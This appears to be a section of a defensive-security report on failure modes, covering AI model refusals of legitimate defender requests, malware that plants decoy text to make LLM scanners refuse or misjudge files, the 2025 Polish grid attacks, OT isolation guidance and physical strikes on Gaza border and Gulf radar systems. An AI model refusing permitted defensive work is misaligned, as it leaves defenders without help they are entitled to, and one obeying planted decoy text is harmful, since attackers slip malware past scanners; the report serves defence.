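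OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of a set of advanced security requests with its ordinary filters and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while the specialised model answered 95.0%. The requests concerned tasks such as bypassing logins and chaining together flaws to break into a system, so the figures don't measure how useful Daybreak Blue is for log analysis, which GPT-5.6 Sol managed well in the Talos experiment. The first two figures show that removing a filter makes little difference where the model's own training is the obstacle.

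Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis, and organisations and individuals can apply. The program requires Anthropic to retain data to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and warns that approved users may still meet some refusals. Talos tested Fable before this change, and the new tiers don't include Fable, so the test doesn't show how well the tiers work.

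A team should apply long before it needs the access, because two days is a long wait during an intrusion. On most of Anthropic's business products, an administrator also has to switch the access on after approval. Approval for a company's own systems doesn't cover its clients, so a firm that investigates attacks for others needs separate approval. Some defenders may not qualify, because Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, given the risk that somebody might use the capabilities for another purpose.

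Verification also makes approved accounts more attractive to attackers, because anyone who took one over would get its loosened filters. Both companies therefore require stronger login protection, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived access keys for Defense Access in December 2026.

### What to do when the model won't answer

The easiest remedy, which ESET and Cohen both advise, is to send a file to other checks when a model refuses it or returns nothing, rather than treat it as approved. A refusal can also be evidence that a file is malicious. Suppose that a scanner reads 10,000 packages a day, that ten contain malware with a decoy, and that the model refuses all ten along with 1% of the harmless packages. About 9% of the roughly 110 refused packages are then malicious, compared with 0.1% of all packages, so a refused package is roughly 90 times as likely to be malicious as one picked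 at random. Finding the decoy itself would narrow the search much further, because a harmless package has little reason to contain text designed to manipulate a scanner.

If every refusal goes to a person, an attacker can waste that person's time by uploading harmless files full of decoys. Reviewing files with other suspicious features first would limit the damage. Cohen also recommends putting the file in a marked block and telling the model to treat its contents as material for analysis. This should help against planted instructions, though models don't reliably separate instructions from data. It will probably help less against refusals, because a filter that weighs the whole input will detect the forbidden subject wherever it appears.

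Checks that don't use a language model are a better second line of defence, since they fail for different reasons. The package that Cohen tested claimed to hold only definitions for programmers, but it ran a program automatically on installation and contained a long, scrambled string that was decoded and run. Simple rules can detect both signs, and the decoy has no effect on them. The rules may miss a new disguise that a model would detect, so ESET recommends combining several methods and several models with human judgement.

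A second model helps most if it comes from a different provider, because two models behind the same filter may both refuse the same file. According to Axios, OpenAI lets security companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build its models into their products, so a business that buys from two of them could be relying on the same model in both products without realising it.

### A model of one's own

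A hosted model can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to any request. An attacker may cut the internet connection, or the defenders may cut it themselves to contain the attack. Governments can also block a model, so a security team could lose access without having done anything wrong. In June 2026, Forlini reports, the US government used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after hearing that somebody had got around Fable's safeguards on security tasks.

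A model on the team's own machines removes these dependencies, and Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test one before an incident. Lee makes the same point for SANS: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He has a good case, because a provider can take days to grant an exception and may refuse it. Until a team has tried its local model on an attack log, it doesn't know whether the model can do the work.

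The local model may well be less capable. *Nuclear-Sabotage Malware Benchmark Trips Up Most Frontier AI Models* describes a test in which the research group SentinelLabs gave several models an eight-stage malware investigation where new evidence kept contradicting earlier conclusions. GLM-5.2 analysed individual pieces well but stalled before the end, as did GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Opus. Only GPT-5.6 Sol finished. A fallback model may therefore be able to sort 17,000 events but still fail at the hardest part of an investigation. This is still graceful degradation, provided that the people using the model know its limits.

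In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia recommends using both local and hosted models and choosing between them according to the job. She teaches a course on local models, which gives some weight to her advice against relying on them alone. Local models keep sensitive data private and can make it cheaper to process large volumes of logs, while hosted models are usually the most capable. Running large models locally requires expensive hardware, which a small company may be unable to justify for an emergency that might never happen.

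Running the model locally doesn't remove refusals that developers trained into it. Llama 3.3, which is also open-weight, refused some of the students' requests. An attacker may also be able to reach a local model if it runs on the network under attack. The model should have its own machines and passwords, and the team should keep an offline copy in case they can't download one during an attack.

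## The attack on Polish wind farms and heat plants in December 2025

An electricity company has to monitor and command its wind farms over long-distance connections. It can't avoid relying on a remote link, as a security team can by running its language model on its own machines. On 29 December 2025, attackers destroyed devices at the far end of such connections at 30 or more sites in Poland. They also attacked two plants that heat people's homes that day.

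Ordinary controllers, relays and firewalls protected the sites, along with the people who ran them. One heat plant also had endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. No AI was defending the sites, but an AI in charge of them would have depended on the same devices to receive readings and send commands.

### What a grid operator sees and commands

Electricity from a wind or solar farm flows to a substation, where a transformer raises the voltage before the power enters the regional grid. The company that runs this grid, the distribution system operator, monitors and controls the connection remotely, and the substation normally has no staff on site.

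The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency response teams, describes the devices involved. A remote terminal unit (RTU) gathers readings for the operator and carries out the operator's commands. A local computer displays the same data to people on site. Protection relays detect electrical faults and automatically disconnect the faulty part. Small converters connect the site's modern network to the older serial cables that grid operators prefer, and a firewall lets maintenance staff log in remotely.

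A substation typically has a main communication link and a backup, often a cellular router. The backup helps if a cable is cut, but not if the RTU is lost, because both links connect to the RTU, which the operator needs to monitor and control the substation.

Polish operators usually require all messages between a substation and their own control system to pass over a serial connection with a simple protocol. This makes it harder for an intruder at a wind farm to break into the control centre.

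### The wind and solar farms

At every affected farm, anyone on the internet could reach the firewall's login page, and a password was enough to log in. According to CERT Polska, companies in this industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to many farms.

Inside, the attackers found RTUs that still had the manufacturers' default passwords. They loaded corrupted firmware (the basic software that runs a device) onto one make of RTU, which then restarted endlessly, and deleted the files on another. They reset the serial converters, changed their passwords and gave them unreachable addresses. They also reset the firewalls, which slowed the repairs and erased evidence. Some of the RTUs could have checked the firmware for a valid signature, but this feature was off by default and none of the owners had turned it on.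 An attacker could have bypassed it anyway through a flaw.

The grid operators suffered both loss of view and loss of control. According to an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), quoted by CyberScoop, the farms kept producing electricity although the operators could no longer monitor or control them as designed. The farms could keep running because an RTU passes on readings and commands but doesn't drive the turbines. This is roughly equivalent to failing open, since each farm continued to operate without supervision. That helped in freezing weather, when people needed the power, but it would have been a problem if a line had become overloaded and the operators had needed the farms to cut their output.

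In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays, which are themselves automatic defences. A farm can generate power without one of its relays, but a short circuit may then do more damage before other equipment isolates the fault.

The attackers' poor workmanship limited the harm a little. They seem to have partly automated the destruction, going through each group of devices in order of network address and giving up on the group after a failure. A failure on one device could therefore spare the devices after it. Some local computers survived because they had a different password.

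ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, or 5% of Poland's output. If 30 farms shared that equally, each would have 40 megawatts. A grid that follows the N-1 rule can easily withstand losing one such farm, but losing all of them at once would be more like losing a large power station. CERT Polska reports that even the loss of all the farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time, but that the attackers had enough access to put the farms' generation at risk.

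Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that the system was never in danger, and the analysis supports him on the national grid. But Dragos, an industrial security company that took part in the response, warns in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* that attackers with the same access at more sites, or with better knowledge of each one, could interrupt supply. It points out that small sites have tight budgets, need remote connections, often fall below the size at which strict rules apply, and tend to share a standard configuration.

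The standard configuration is the worst of these problems because it makes the farms fail together. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of obtaining any given password. If 30 farms have separate passwords, he can expect to get into three and has almost no chance of getting into all 30. If they share one password, the average is still three, but he has a 10% chance of getting into all 30 and a 90% chance of getting into none.

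### The large heat plant

One of the plants attacked on 29 December was a combined heat and power plant, which generates electricity and uses the leftover heat to warm buildings. It supplies almost half a million customers. The attackers targeted the data on its computers with a wiper, a program that destroys files with no ransom demand.

Intruders had been active in the plant's network since at least the spring, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was responsible throughout. The EDR had detected a probable theft of passwords months before the attack, but the intruders still copied the plant's entire password database in July. An alert like this gives defenders a chance to prevent an attack only if someone traces it back to the intruder.

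On the morning of the 29th, the attackers used the server that manages the plant's computers to distribute the wiper, known as DynoWiper. Antivirus software did not recognise the file. The EDR stopped it with canary files, decoys that trigger an alarm when a program starts to change them. By then the wiper was running on more than 100 machines, and the EDR halted the overwriting on all of them. A slightly altered version failed later that day. The canary method worked against a new wiper because it requires no AI and no previous knowledge of the malware.

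ESET says that its product blocked DynoWiper at a Polish energy company, and the file names it lists match those found at this plant. ESET has an interest in making this claim, but CERT Polska also credits the plant's EDR with blocking the wiper, without naming the product. Ransomware groups now routinely try to switch off EDR first, but CERT Polska describes no such attempt here. The attackers had administrator rights, so they might have been able to do it.

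The attackers did get around the plant's EDR on at least one server. They started it with a different operating system, on which the EDR presumably wasn't running, and overwrote parts of the disks. The plant lost some data, but its customers kept their heating.

(A manufacturing company attacked on the same day had a different wiper, and CERT Polska believes that a language model wrote much of it. The code contained nonsensical comments, and a shortcut meant to speed up the destruction actually slowed it down.)

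### The smaller heat plant

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed that the attackers had hit another heat plant that morning, which supplies about 50,000 residents. It is the only Polish energy site where they are known to have stopped a physical process.

At about seven o'clock, a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down. The attackers had switched the industrial controllers to "stop" and set passwords so that the staff could not restart or reprogram them. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant blamed them and reported the event only for information. Engineers at the Saudi plant had made a similar mistake after the first Triton shutdown. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and treated this one as suspicious from the beginning.

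The staff started repairs without knowing the cause. From about 7:30 they returned the controllers to factory settings and loaded backup copies of the control programs. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* found that the intruder remained active on the network until about 10:10, so he could have undone their work for more than two and a half hours. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. But the reset erased the controllers' logs, and the investigation took over three months.

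Investigators eventually traced the intruder to one of the wind farms. The intruder had gone from the farm's firewall to its cellular router, and from there into a private mobile network that the grid operator used to reach its substations. The heat plant had a controller on the same network, with its own SIM card and a default password, and it was also connected to the plant's industrial equipment.

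The operator had used serial connections to protect its own control centre, but it had set no rules for the router's administration page. The private network also let any device contact any other, so a wind farm and a heat plant that had no reason to communicate were two steps apart. MITRE recommends backups such as a mobile link beside a wired one, but here the mobile link gave the attackers a new route. CERT Polska found that this configuration is common in Poland and believes it is common elsewhere. It advises operators to block traffic between devices on such networks. It also advises plant owners who can't check how a private mobile network is protected to trust it no more than the internet.

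The plant's firewall withstood repeated attempts to log in, and the attackers failed to connect to one make of motor drive because they tried the wrong port. But the plant recovered so quickly mainly because people were on site with backups to load.

### Who was responsible

All the published analyses point to Russia, but they differ on which group carried out the attack. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers the attackers used largely overlapped with those of a group called Static Tundra. Analysts link this group to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service (The Hacker News, 2026). Static Tundra had a record of spying on energy companies, and CERT Polska calls this the first destructive attack publicly attributed to the group.

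ESET (2026) attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group within Russian military intelligence, because DynoWiper resembled wipers that Sandworm had used before. Dragos attributed it with moderate confidence to a group that overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska also noticed the resemblance but considered it too general to determine whether Sandworm had any part in the attack.

CERT Polska's case seems stronger because it rests on equipment used in several stages of this attack, whereas programmers can copy the general design of a wiper. Both findings could be right if one group supplied the access and the other the malware, but nobody has shown that this happened.

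### Ukraine in 2015

Sandworm had attacked Ukraine's power grid almost exactly ten years earlier, causing a blackout that affected more than 230,000 people, according to ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026). The attackers took over computers in the control rooms of regional grid companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations while the operators could only watch. They then disabled the converters that connected the control rooms to the substations, so that nobody could close the breakers remotely. Crews drove out and closed them by hand. Power returned within hours, but the companies kept running parts of the grid manually long afterwards.

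The attackers disabled the same kind of converter in Poland, but the farms' customers noticed nothing. The main difference is that the attackers in Ukraine changed the state of the grid before they cut the connection. A substation that loses contact keeps delivering electricity if its breakers are closed, but delivers none if they are open. The same effect occurs in the control loops discussed earlier, where blocking data does little harm to a system that has already settled. At the smaller heat plant in Poland, the attackers stopped the turbine before locking the controls, following the same order as in Ukraine.

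Dragos also notes that the attackers in 2015 went for control centres, while those in 2025 went for many small sites at the edge of the grid. No single small site matters much, but somebody has to visit each one to repair it. For example, if each visit took four hours including the drive, five crews would need three eight-hour days to repair 30 sites, assuming every repair succeeded. Phil Tonkin of Dragos told SecurityWeek that some devices in Poland were too badly damaged to restore in the field, so those sites needed replacements.

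### When nobody can take over by hand

The Ukrainian crews had breakers they could operate by hand, and they knew how. In a newer system, either may be missing. A crew can disconnect a solar farm with a switch, but only software can adjust the output of thousands of panels from minute to minute as the grid requires. Even where manual operation is possible, a company may no longer employ enough people to do it at every site at once.

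Such a site needs an automatic on-site fallback that tells it what to do when contact fails. If every farm shuts down when it loses contact with its operator, an attacker who wants to remove 1.2 gigawatts from the grid only has to break the connections, which the attackers in Poland managed to do. If every farm continues at full power, the operator can't reduce the supply when it needs to. A better rule might be to continue for a set time and then move slowly to a moderate level, with different delays at different farms so that they don't all change together. Each farm's own relays would still disconnect it immediately if there were an electrical fault.

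The fallback must also survive the attack. A safe setting stored in the RTU is useless once the RTU has lost its firmware, so it has to be stored in the turbines' or panels' own controllers, or in a separate device that the attackers can't reach through the same firewall with the same password.

### The plan to disconnect on purpose

Governments have responded by asking operators to prepare to disconnect their own systems before an attacker does. The idea came from Australia two months before the Polish attack. Through its CI Fortify programme, the cyber security centre of Australia's signals intelligence agency (ASD's ACSC, 2025) asked operators of critical infrastructure to be able to disconnect their most important OT from every other network for three months while still providing essential services. It also asked them to be able to rebuild that OT completely from backups stored offline.

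CISA adopted the programme in 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA wants operators to assume that, in a conflict, telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and the enemy will already have some access to their OT. The second assumption is sensible, given that attackers were in the smaller Polish plant for 11 days and probably in the larger one for months. CISA wants operators to be able to run safely in isolation for "weeks to months", rather than the three months Australia specifies. In DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026), CISA's Matthew Rogers says the programme is about what to do when cybersecurity fails.

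In July 2026 ASD's ACSC (2026) and its partners explained how to isolate vital systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems* lists agencies from New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States among the partners. An operator first identifies the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service. It then decides which customers must have that service, such as hospitals or military bases, and how much they need. Next it groups its equipment by importance and exposure, and records every connection to the important equipment, including those that pass over mobile networks or belong to suppliers. Finally, it builds the points where it can disconnect, and writes and tests a plan for using them.

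The guidance distinguishes separation from isolation. OT is physically separate if it shares no switches, routers or computers with other networks. Isolation is the ability to disconnect OT and keep working. The guidance rates software settings that divide a shared network as only minimally effective. Many of the Polish farms had divided their networks this way, but the attackers had administrator rights on the firewall that enforced the divisions, so they could give themselves access to every part.

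An operator can also disconnect its OT in stages. In the guidance's example, an imaginary transmission company first blocks staff who work from home from reaching the OT, then blocks remote access from its own offices. Next it cuts the links between the OT and its other systems, then the less important links to other OT networks, and finally everything else. The company decides beforehand what will trigger each stage, so that it doesn't have to argue about it during an attack, and keeps the plan on paper.

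### Hidden dependencies

An isolated plant can fail because it relies on a service that nobody thought of as part of the plant. Industrial computers commonly check passwords against a central login service, which may run on the office network. They may also find one another through a naming service, which translates computer names into network addresses, and may get the time from the internet. If the plant loses any of these services, its computers may stop working together even though they are undamaged.

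Some of these failures take weeks to appear. If two computers lose their common source of time and their clocks drift apart by four seconds a day, they will differ by five minutes after 75 days, which is the usual limit for logging in on a Windows network. The plant's isolation plan would pass a one-day test, but staff would still be locked out before the three months were up. Digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity, can cause similar delayed failures if they expire while the service that renews them is out of reach.

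The guidance recommends moving these services inside the OT network and testing the isolation of all important systems together. If systems are isolated one at a time, each may keep working only because the others are still connected, so the tests can miss dependencies between them. TechInformed reports that supplier contracts and software licences can also hinder isolation.

In a national emergency, every company may call the same repair firms and order the same spare parts, so the guidance tells operators to rely on fewer outsiders.

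### What isolation costs

When a grid operator isolates a wind farm completely, it loses the same view and control that the attackers in Poland wanted to destroy. The devices stay intact, and reconnecting them is much easier than replacing 30 RTUs in a snowstorm, but until then the operator has to run the grid without them. The guidance acknowledges that complete isolation may not be feasible for companies with widely scattered sites. It advises these companies to use dedicated cables where they can, encrypt everything that crosses other companies' networks, and treat those networks as hostile. For a wind farm this is surely better advice than disconnection, because most of the operator's control over it depends on the link.

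Staff on an isolated network also have to transfer by hand the data that used to pass between networks automatically. An hourly transfer that takes a person ten minutes adds four hours of work a day, or 360 hours over 90 days, and a large plant has many such transfers. Software goes without updates. People carry files in on memory sticks, which can also carry malware, and the machines that scan the sticks may be out of date too. Outside analysts see less of what is happening, and a company whose EDR or language model runs in the cloud loses that part of its defence.

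Disconnecting can cause the disruption an attacker wants if a company isn't ready for it. ASD's ACSC gives the example of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company that shut down its pipeline as a precaution in 2021 after a break-in on its office network. The shutdown caused fuel shortages along the east coast for a week. An enemy who can make an attack look imminent may likewise persuade operators to blind themselves by disconnecting, perhaps repeatedly. The graduated plan helps because its early stages cause little disruption and a company can stay at one of them for a long time.

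Disconnecting early enough is also difficult. The smaller Polish plant could have kept the intruder out by disconnecting on 17 December, the day before he is known to have started scanning the mobile network, but nobody knew he was coming. It would also have had to disconnect the cellular controller, because he could still have got in that way if the plant had cut only the office network and the internet. DynoWiper does not communicate with its makers, so disconnecting a computer on which it is already running would not stop it. For this reason, the Australian programme pairs isolation with rebuilding, and backups ended the outage at the smaller plant.

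### Keeping a plant safe when its AI fails

Four weeks before the Polish attack, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The document treats AI as another component that can break or be attacked. It tells operators to make sure any process run with AI can revert to ordinary automation or manual control, to decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be to trigger that switch, and to include ways of bypassing the AI in their emergency procedures. It says large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology.

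Several of its recommendations limit what an attacker can gain by taking over the AI. The plant should send data out to the AI instead of giving it permanent access. Operators should ask suppliers whether a product works without the internet and whether its AI features can be turned off. An AI should not actively control equipment without a human involved, because a problem can grow before anybody notices.

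This is sound engineering advice, but it leaves the hardest part to the operator. The agencies give no numbers for the thresholds and admit that current AI standards mostly concern office systems. A threshold also works only if somebody can tell that the AI's results are bad. If false readings have misled the AI, ordinary automation that uses the same sensors will be misled too. The agencies suggest training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound and feel of a machine, which a remote attacker can't easily falsify. They also warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, so a company whose fallback is manual operation has to keep practising it.

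The agencies say some modern controllers already run small predictive models. Corrupted firmware would disable such a model too, so the model's fallback should be on a separate device.

The requirement for human involvement is hardest to meet at an unmanned site, because the human depends on a remote connection. If that connection fails, the AI must either act alone or give up control. AICA, on its military vehicle, would act alone. The agencies' principles suggest that an AI at a wind farm should instead hand control to simple automation with fixed limits. The Polish farms had no AI, and they kept generating electricity throughout the attack without instructions from anyone.

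## Physical strikes on the Gaza border system and on Gulf missile-defence radars

The attackers in Poland wrecked equipment over network connections. An attacker can also blind a defence by striking its cameras, radars and antennas, which have to stand in the open to work. Hamas did this to the barrier around the Gaza Strip on 7 October 2023, and Iran did it to missile-defence sites around the Persian Gulf from 28 February 2026.

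Published accounts of both defences describe ordinary automation rather than AI. On the Gaza border, sensors raised the alarm automatically, but people checked the screens and fired the guns. In the Gulf, crews supervise computers that track incoming missiles and calculate where an interceptor can meet them, because people could not calculate this in time.

### The system on the Gaza border

The barrier ran for about 65 kilometres, with a six-metre fence above ground and a concrete layer below it to stop tunnels. PBS's *Failure at the Fence*, a documentary made with The Washington Post, describes surveillance towers with cameras, radar, and infrared and laser sensors that could spot people almost ten kilometres away, according to the manufacturer. Tethered balloons held long-range cameras above trouble spots. Other towers, which soldiers called "See-Shoot", stood every few hundred metres,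 and each combined sensors with a remote-controlled heavy machine gun.

The towers sent their pictures to control rooms near the border, where lookouts watched them. When a sensor raised an alert, the operator had to see a weapon and a threat before shooting at anyone. Rotem Horowitz, who did the job for two years, told PBS that operators usually fired near people to warn them off. The lookouts also directed troops on the ground.

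Almost everything therefore depended on the links between the fence and the control rooms. A See-Shoot tower was both a sensor and an actuator, so if its link failed, the operator lost both the sensor feed and control of the gun, even if both devices were undamaged. Troops who relied on the lookouts for directions lost those too. Much of this traffic seems to have passed through a limited number of communication towers, so dozens of cameras offered little redundancy against an attack on the towers (see the common-cause calculation earlier). Dany Tirza, a retired colonel who once ran the military's fence administration, told PBS that the command system for the whole area was built on a single control system.

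### What the attackers hit, and in what order

The attack of 7 October 2023 began with rocket fire, at 6:29 a.m. according to the Israeli military's inquiry, as reported in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*, or at about 6:20 according to Page (2025) in *Drones and the Hamas-led Attack of 7 October 2023*. The rockets drove soldiers into shelters. Rubin and Morris's *How Hamas broke through Israel’s border defenses during Oct. 7 attack* reports that the noise of Israel's interceptors then drowned out the snipers who were shooting at cameras along the fence and the drones that were bombing the watchtowers. INSS's *Life and Death in the Hands of the Drone* describes pictures, published by Hamas's military wing, of drones with explosives on the generators at the base of communication towers, which cannot transmit without power even if they are still standing.

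Ground units blew holes in the fence at the same time or minutes later. The military eventually counted 114 breaches and about 5,500 people who crossed, a few of them by boat or paraglider. That averages one breach about every 570 metres and nearly 50 people per breach. Even an undamaged system would have struggled, because no control room had enough operators to deal with so many intruders at once.

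At first, the lookouts could still see the attackers. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* gives the military's minute-by-minute account of the base at Nahal Oz, a few hundred metres from the border. A lookout reported the first attackers at 6:31, before they breached the fence. Another reported an explosion at the fence at 6:33, and a third reported a new breach at 6:38. By 6:42 the lookouts' commander had described the positions of both sides to all the forces in the area. At another base, lookouts reported more than 100 attackers at ten points at 6:31, according to Ynet's *IDF base captured for hours*. But at Kissufim, a lookout said the attackers shot at the cameras until nobody there could observe the border, according to The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*.

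The defenders at Nahal Oz lost the ability to act before they lost the ability to see. The lookouts reported the breach at 6:38 and tried to get a neighbouring outpost to fire mortars at it, but communication problems and fighting at the outpost prevented this. At 7:08 attackers broke into the base, and the lookouts' commander heard them approaching and started the procedure for abandoning positions. Around noon the control room and the room next to it were on fire with 22 soldiers sheltering inside, most of whom died. In all, the attackers killed 53 soldiers at the base, including 16 lookouts.

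Other units attacked the regional headquarters near Re'im. Alon Eviatar, a reserve lieutenant colonel, told Rubin and Morris that the headquarters lost all its communications, its antennas and the systems that activated the fence's sensors. An analysis from the Middle East Institute mentions reports that Hamas also jammed communications out of the military's southern Gaza headquarters. The army denied rumours of a cyberattack.

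Commanders further away then lost their view of the fighting. FDD (2025) quotes the inquiry's finding that the attack severely disrupted the southern brigade's chain of command and kept the general staff from forming an accurate picture. The Gaza Division, which was responsible for the border, was effectively defeated for several hours, and JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct. 7* quotes the inquiry as saying that nobody understood this at the time. The underground command centre in Tel Aviv sent its first deployment orders at 7:43, according to The Irish Times' *Where was the Israeli military on October 7th* (2023). The invasion had begun more than an hour earlier, but the country's military leaders still hadn't recognised it as an invasion.

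Aircraft arrived but had trouble choosing targets. Tirza said that helicopter crews could not shoot unless someone on the ground told them where each side's forces were. According to the Nahal Oz inquiry, for example, pilots spotted a military vehicle that attackers had stolen from the base, but held their fire because it might have contained kidnapped soldiers. Their decision is hard to fault given what they knew.

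About 1,200 people died that day, most of them civilians, and the attackers took 251 hostages.

### What kept working

Troops at a training base in Zikim, near the northern end of the border, belonged to a separate command centre, and their radios and phones kept working. The duty officer reported a rocket strike to the brigade commander, who drove to the base and held it. Seven soldiers died defending it. This is the best evidence that the shared command system made matters worse elsewhere, though Zikim may also have faced fewer attackers than the bases further south.

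Some of the guns also survived. At the village of Netiv HaAsara, one See-Shoot operator stopped a double-digit number of attackers, according to Ynet's *37 soldiers didn't stop 3 terrorists from killing 17 civilians*. The sector had four guns, but only one control station worked that morning, so the operator could use only one gun at a time and had to choose which.

Staff at the Yiftach outpost told a lookout, Isabella Sanger, that all five See-Shoot systems were down. She tested them anyway, found one camera that still worked, fired a test round and then used the gun against attackers who were trying to escape. This is her own account in Ynet's *Battle at Yiftach Outpost*, though the military's investigation also credits her with the shooting. When a system is partly destroyed, operators who wrongly believe a component is dead lose its use just as if it had been destroyed, and checking takes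 only a few seconds.

Elsewhere, reservists drove south without orders and used word of mouth and WhatsApp to find people to rescue, according to Rubin and Morris. These channels also failed in places. The security squad at Kissufim received a voice message at 6:45 and lost its internet connection soon afterwards.

### How much the drones did

The military's inquiry counted 57 drones. Security experts who analysed footage for Rubin and Morris counted more than 100, and Page gives the same figure but cautions that it is hard to confirm. Hamas claims that it also launched 35 larger drones designed to crash into their targets, but Page found no independent evidence for this. The totals may differ because they cover different types of drone, or because several videos show the same drone.

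Sources differ more on the effect of the strikes than on the numbers. INSS writes that Hamas paralysed the entire communications infrastructure and created critical blind spots. Page considers the precise strikes on observation and communication towers key to the assault. PBS reporters were more cautious. They verified videos of drones or other weapons hitting at least two of the See-Shoot towers marked on a map, but concluded that video alone rarely shows how badly a tower was damaged. Hamas also chose which videos to publish and had no reason to include strikes that missed.

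Israel's defence ministry disagrees with INSS. It told The Jerusalem Post that the barrier's sensors did provide early warning and real-time information, and that the fence was built to stop infiltrators rather than a mass assault with explosives. The ministry is defending its own project, but the lookouts' reports from Nahal Oz support its claim about the sensors.

The military's own inquiries may not settle the question. A later review graded 25 of them, and Ynet reports that the one on low-altitude threats such as drones and paragliders got the middle grade, for work that was partial or short of conclusions. The drones and snipers most likely blinded some stretches of the border and not others, and the loss of communications and headquarters probably did more harm than the loss of cameras. Drones caused part of the damage to communications and headquarters, but men who entered on foot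 with rifles and explosives caused much of it.

### Faults that were there before the attack

Some equipment was not working before the attack. PBS found that three of the seven surveillance balloons were out of service, with cameras so old that nobody made them any more. Israel National News, reporting on the inquiry into intelligence gathering, says that three of five were working. Sokol reports in *IDF surveillance troops testify to glitches, neglect, no warfare training* that a former surveillance soldier told a civilian commission about broken cameras. A system to detect and counter small drones was in place on the border but wasn't yet operational, and its final tests were due a few days later.

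The control rooms were also badly located. The one at Nahal Oz was visible from Gaza, and Hamas had collected a lot of information about it. The military had prepared it for rockets and mortars but not for gunmen, and had provided a fire extinguisher.

Few troops were there to defend the border. It was a holiday weekend, and Nahal Oz had 162 soldiers, about half the usual number. A single sentry guarded the base, and its machine guns were locked in a store. Netiv HaAsara once had about 40 soldiers but had only a small squad by 2023. According to Ynet, the inquiry concluded that confidence in the barrier led the military to station fewer troops along it. In effect, the military had replaced troops with sensors, though it would need those troops if the sensors failed.

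Finally, commanders misread warnings that working sensors and spies had delivered. The army had obtained Hamas's attack plan in 2022 and dismissed it as unrealistic. Signs of an attack appeared from about 9 p.m. the evening before, including preparations to fire rockets and the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. The operator of the only drone over Gaza that night noticed unusual activity, and Ynet's *‘We were surprised, not traitors’* says his superiors took it for an exercise. At about 3:30 a.m. the head of Southern Command listed a surprise raid among the possibilities, according to Channel 12 findings reported by Israel National News. The order that followed was to raise readiness without visibly moving tanks or aircraft, to avoid provoking Hamas.

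In Israel Hayom's *How the Israeli Air Force caught completely off guard by Hamas* (2025), a source familiar with the intelligence says that the information available that night did not allow a definite conclusion. That may be true, but the simple precautions didn't require one. Two tanks near Netiv HaAsara had orders to stay away from their usual positions that morning. The inquiry found that they would otherwise have met the attackers advancing on the village.

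These failures need separate remedies. A better camera would not have helped a commander who thought the pictures showed an exercise. An accurate warning at midnight would have made the loss of the towers at 6:30 far less harmful.

### How radars guide interceptors

The Gulf defences, by contrast, must intercept ballistic missiles, which may arrive within minutes of launch. The engine burns only at the start of the flight. The missile then coasts along an arc, often partly through space, and its path is predictable enough for another missile to hit it.

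Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch and give the first warning. An early-warning radar picks up the missile as it rises above the horizon and estimates where it is going. A fire-control radar then tracks it far more precisely. Computers use this track to calculate where an interceptor can meet the missile. The crew launches the interceptor, and the system sends it course corrections until the interceptor's own sensor can find the target.

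The AN/FPS-132 in Qatar is an early-warning radar the size of a building. Its three flat faces cover the whole horizon, and it can detect ballistic missiles up to 5,000 kilometres away, according to The Aviationist (2026). The AN/TPY-2 is a fire-control radar mounted on trailers. It serves THAAD, the American system that intercepts missiles at high altitude. It can also operate alone as a forward sensor or pass data to the shorter-range Patriot system. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* reports that the manufacturer has produced only 16 for all customers.

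A THAAD battery has several launchers but depends on one main radar, without which even intact interceptors cannot be directed to a target. Tom Karako, who directs a missile-defence project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, says that destroying the radar disables the whole battery.

### Which radars Iran hit

Iran began its attacks on the first day of the war in response to an American and Israeli air campaign. For the ABC News article *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck*, Beaule, Charalambous and Inal (2026) analysed satellite images and verified videos and counted at least ten radar sites hit by mid-March, though a map in the article gives nine. The evidence is thinner than it would be in peacetime because one major satellite company delayed its images of the region by 14 days, another doesn't share images of American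 military sites, and the Pentagon does not discuss damage.

There is good evidence that the AN/TPY-2 radar at Muwaffaq Salti air base in Jordan was damaged. Satellite images showed damage to the buildings that housed it, and a Jordanian source confirmed to Beaule and colleagues that the radar itself was damaged. TWZ concluded that Iran had apparently destroyed it, and cited a Wall Street Journal report that the American military was rushing to replace it.

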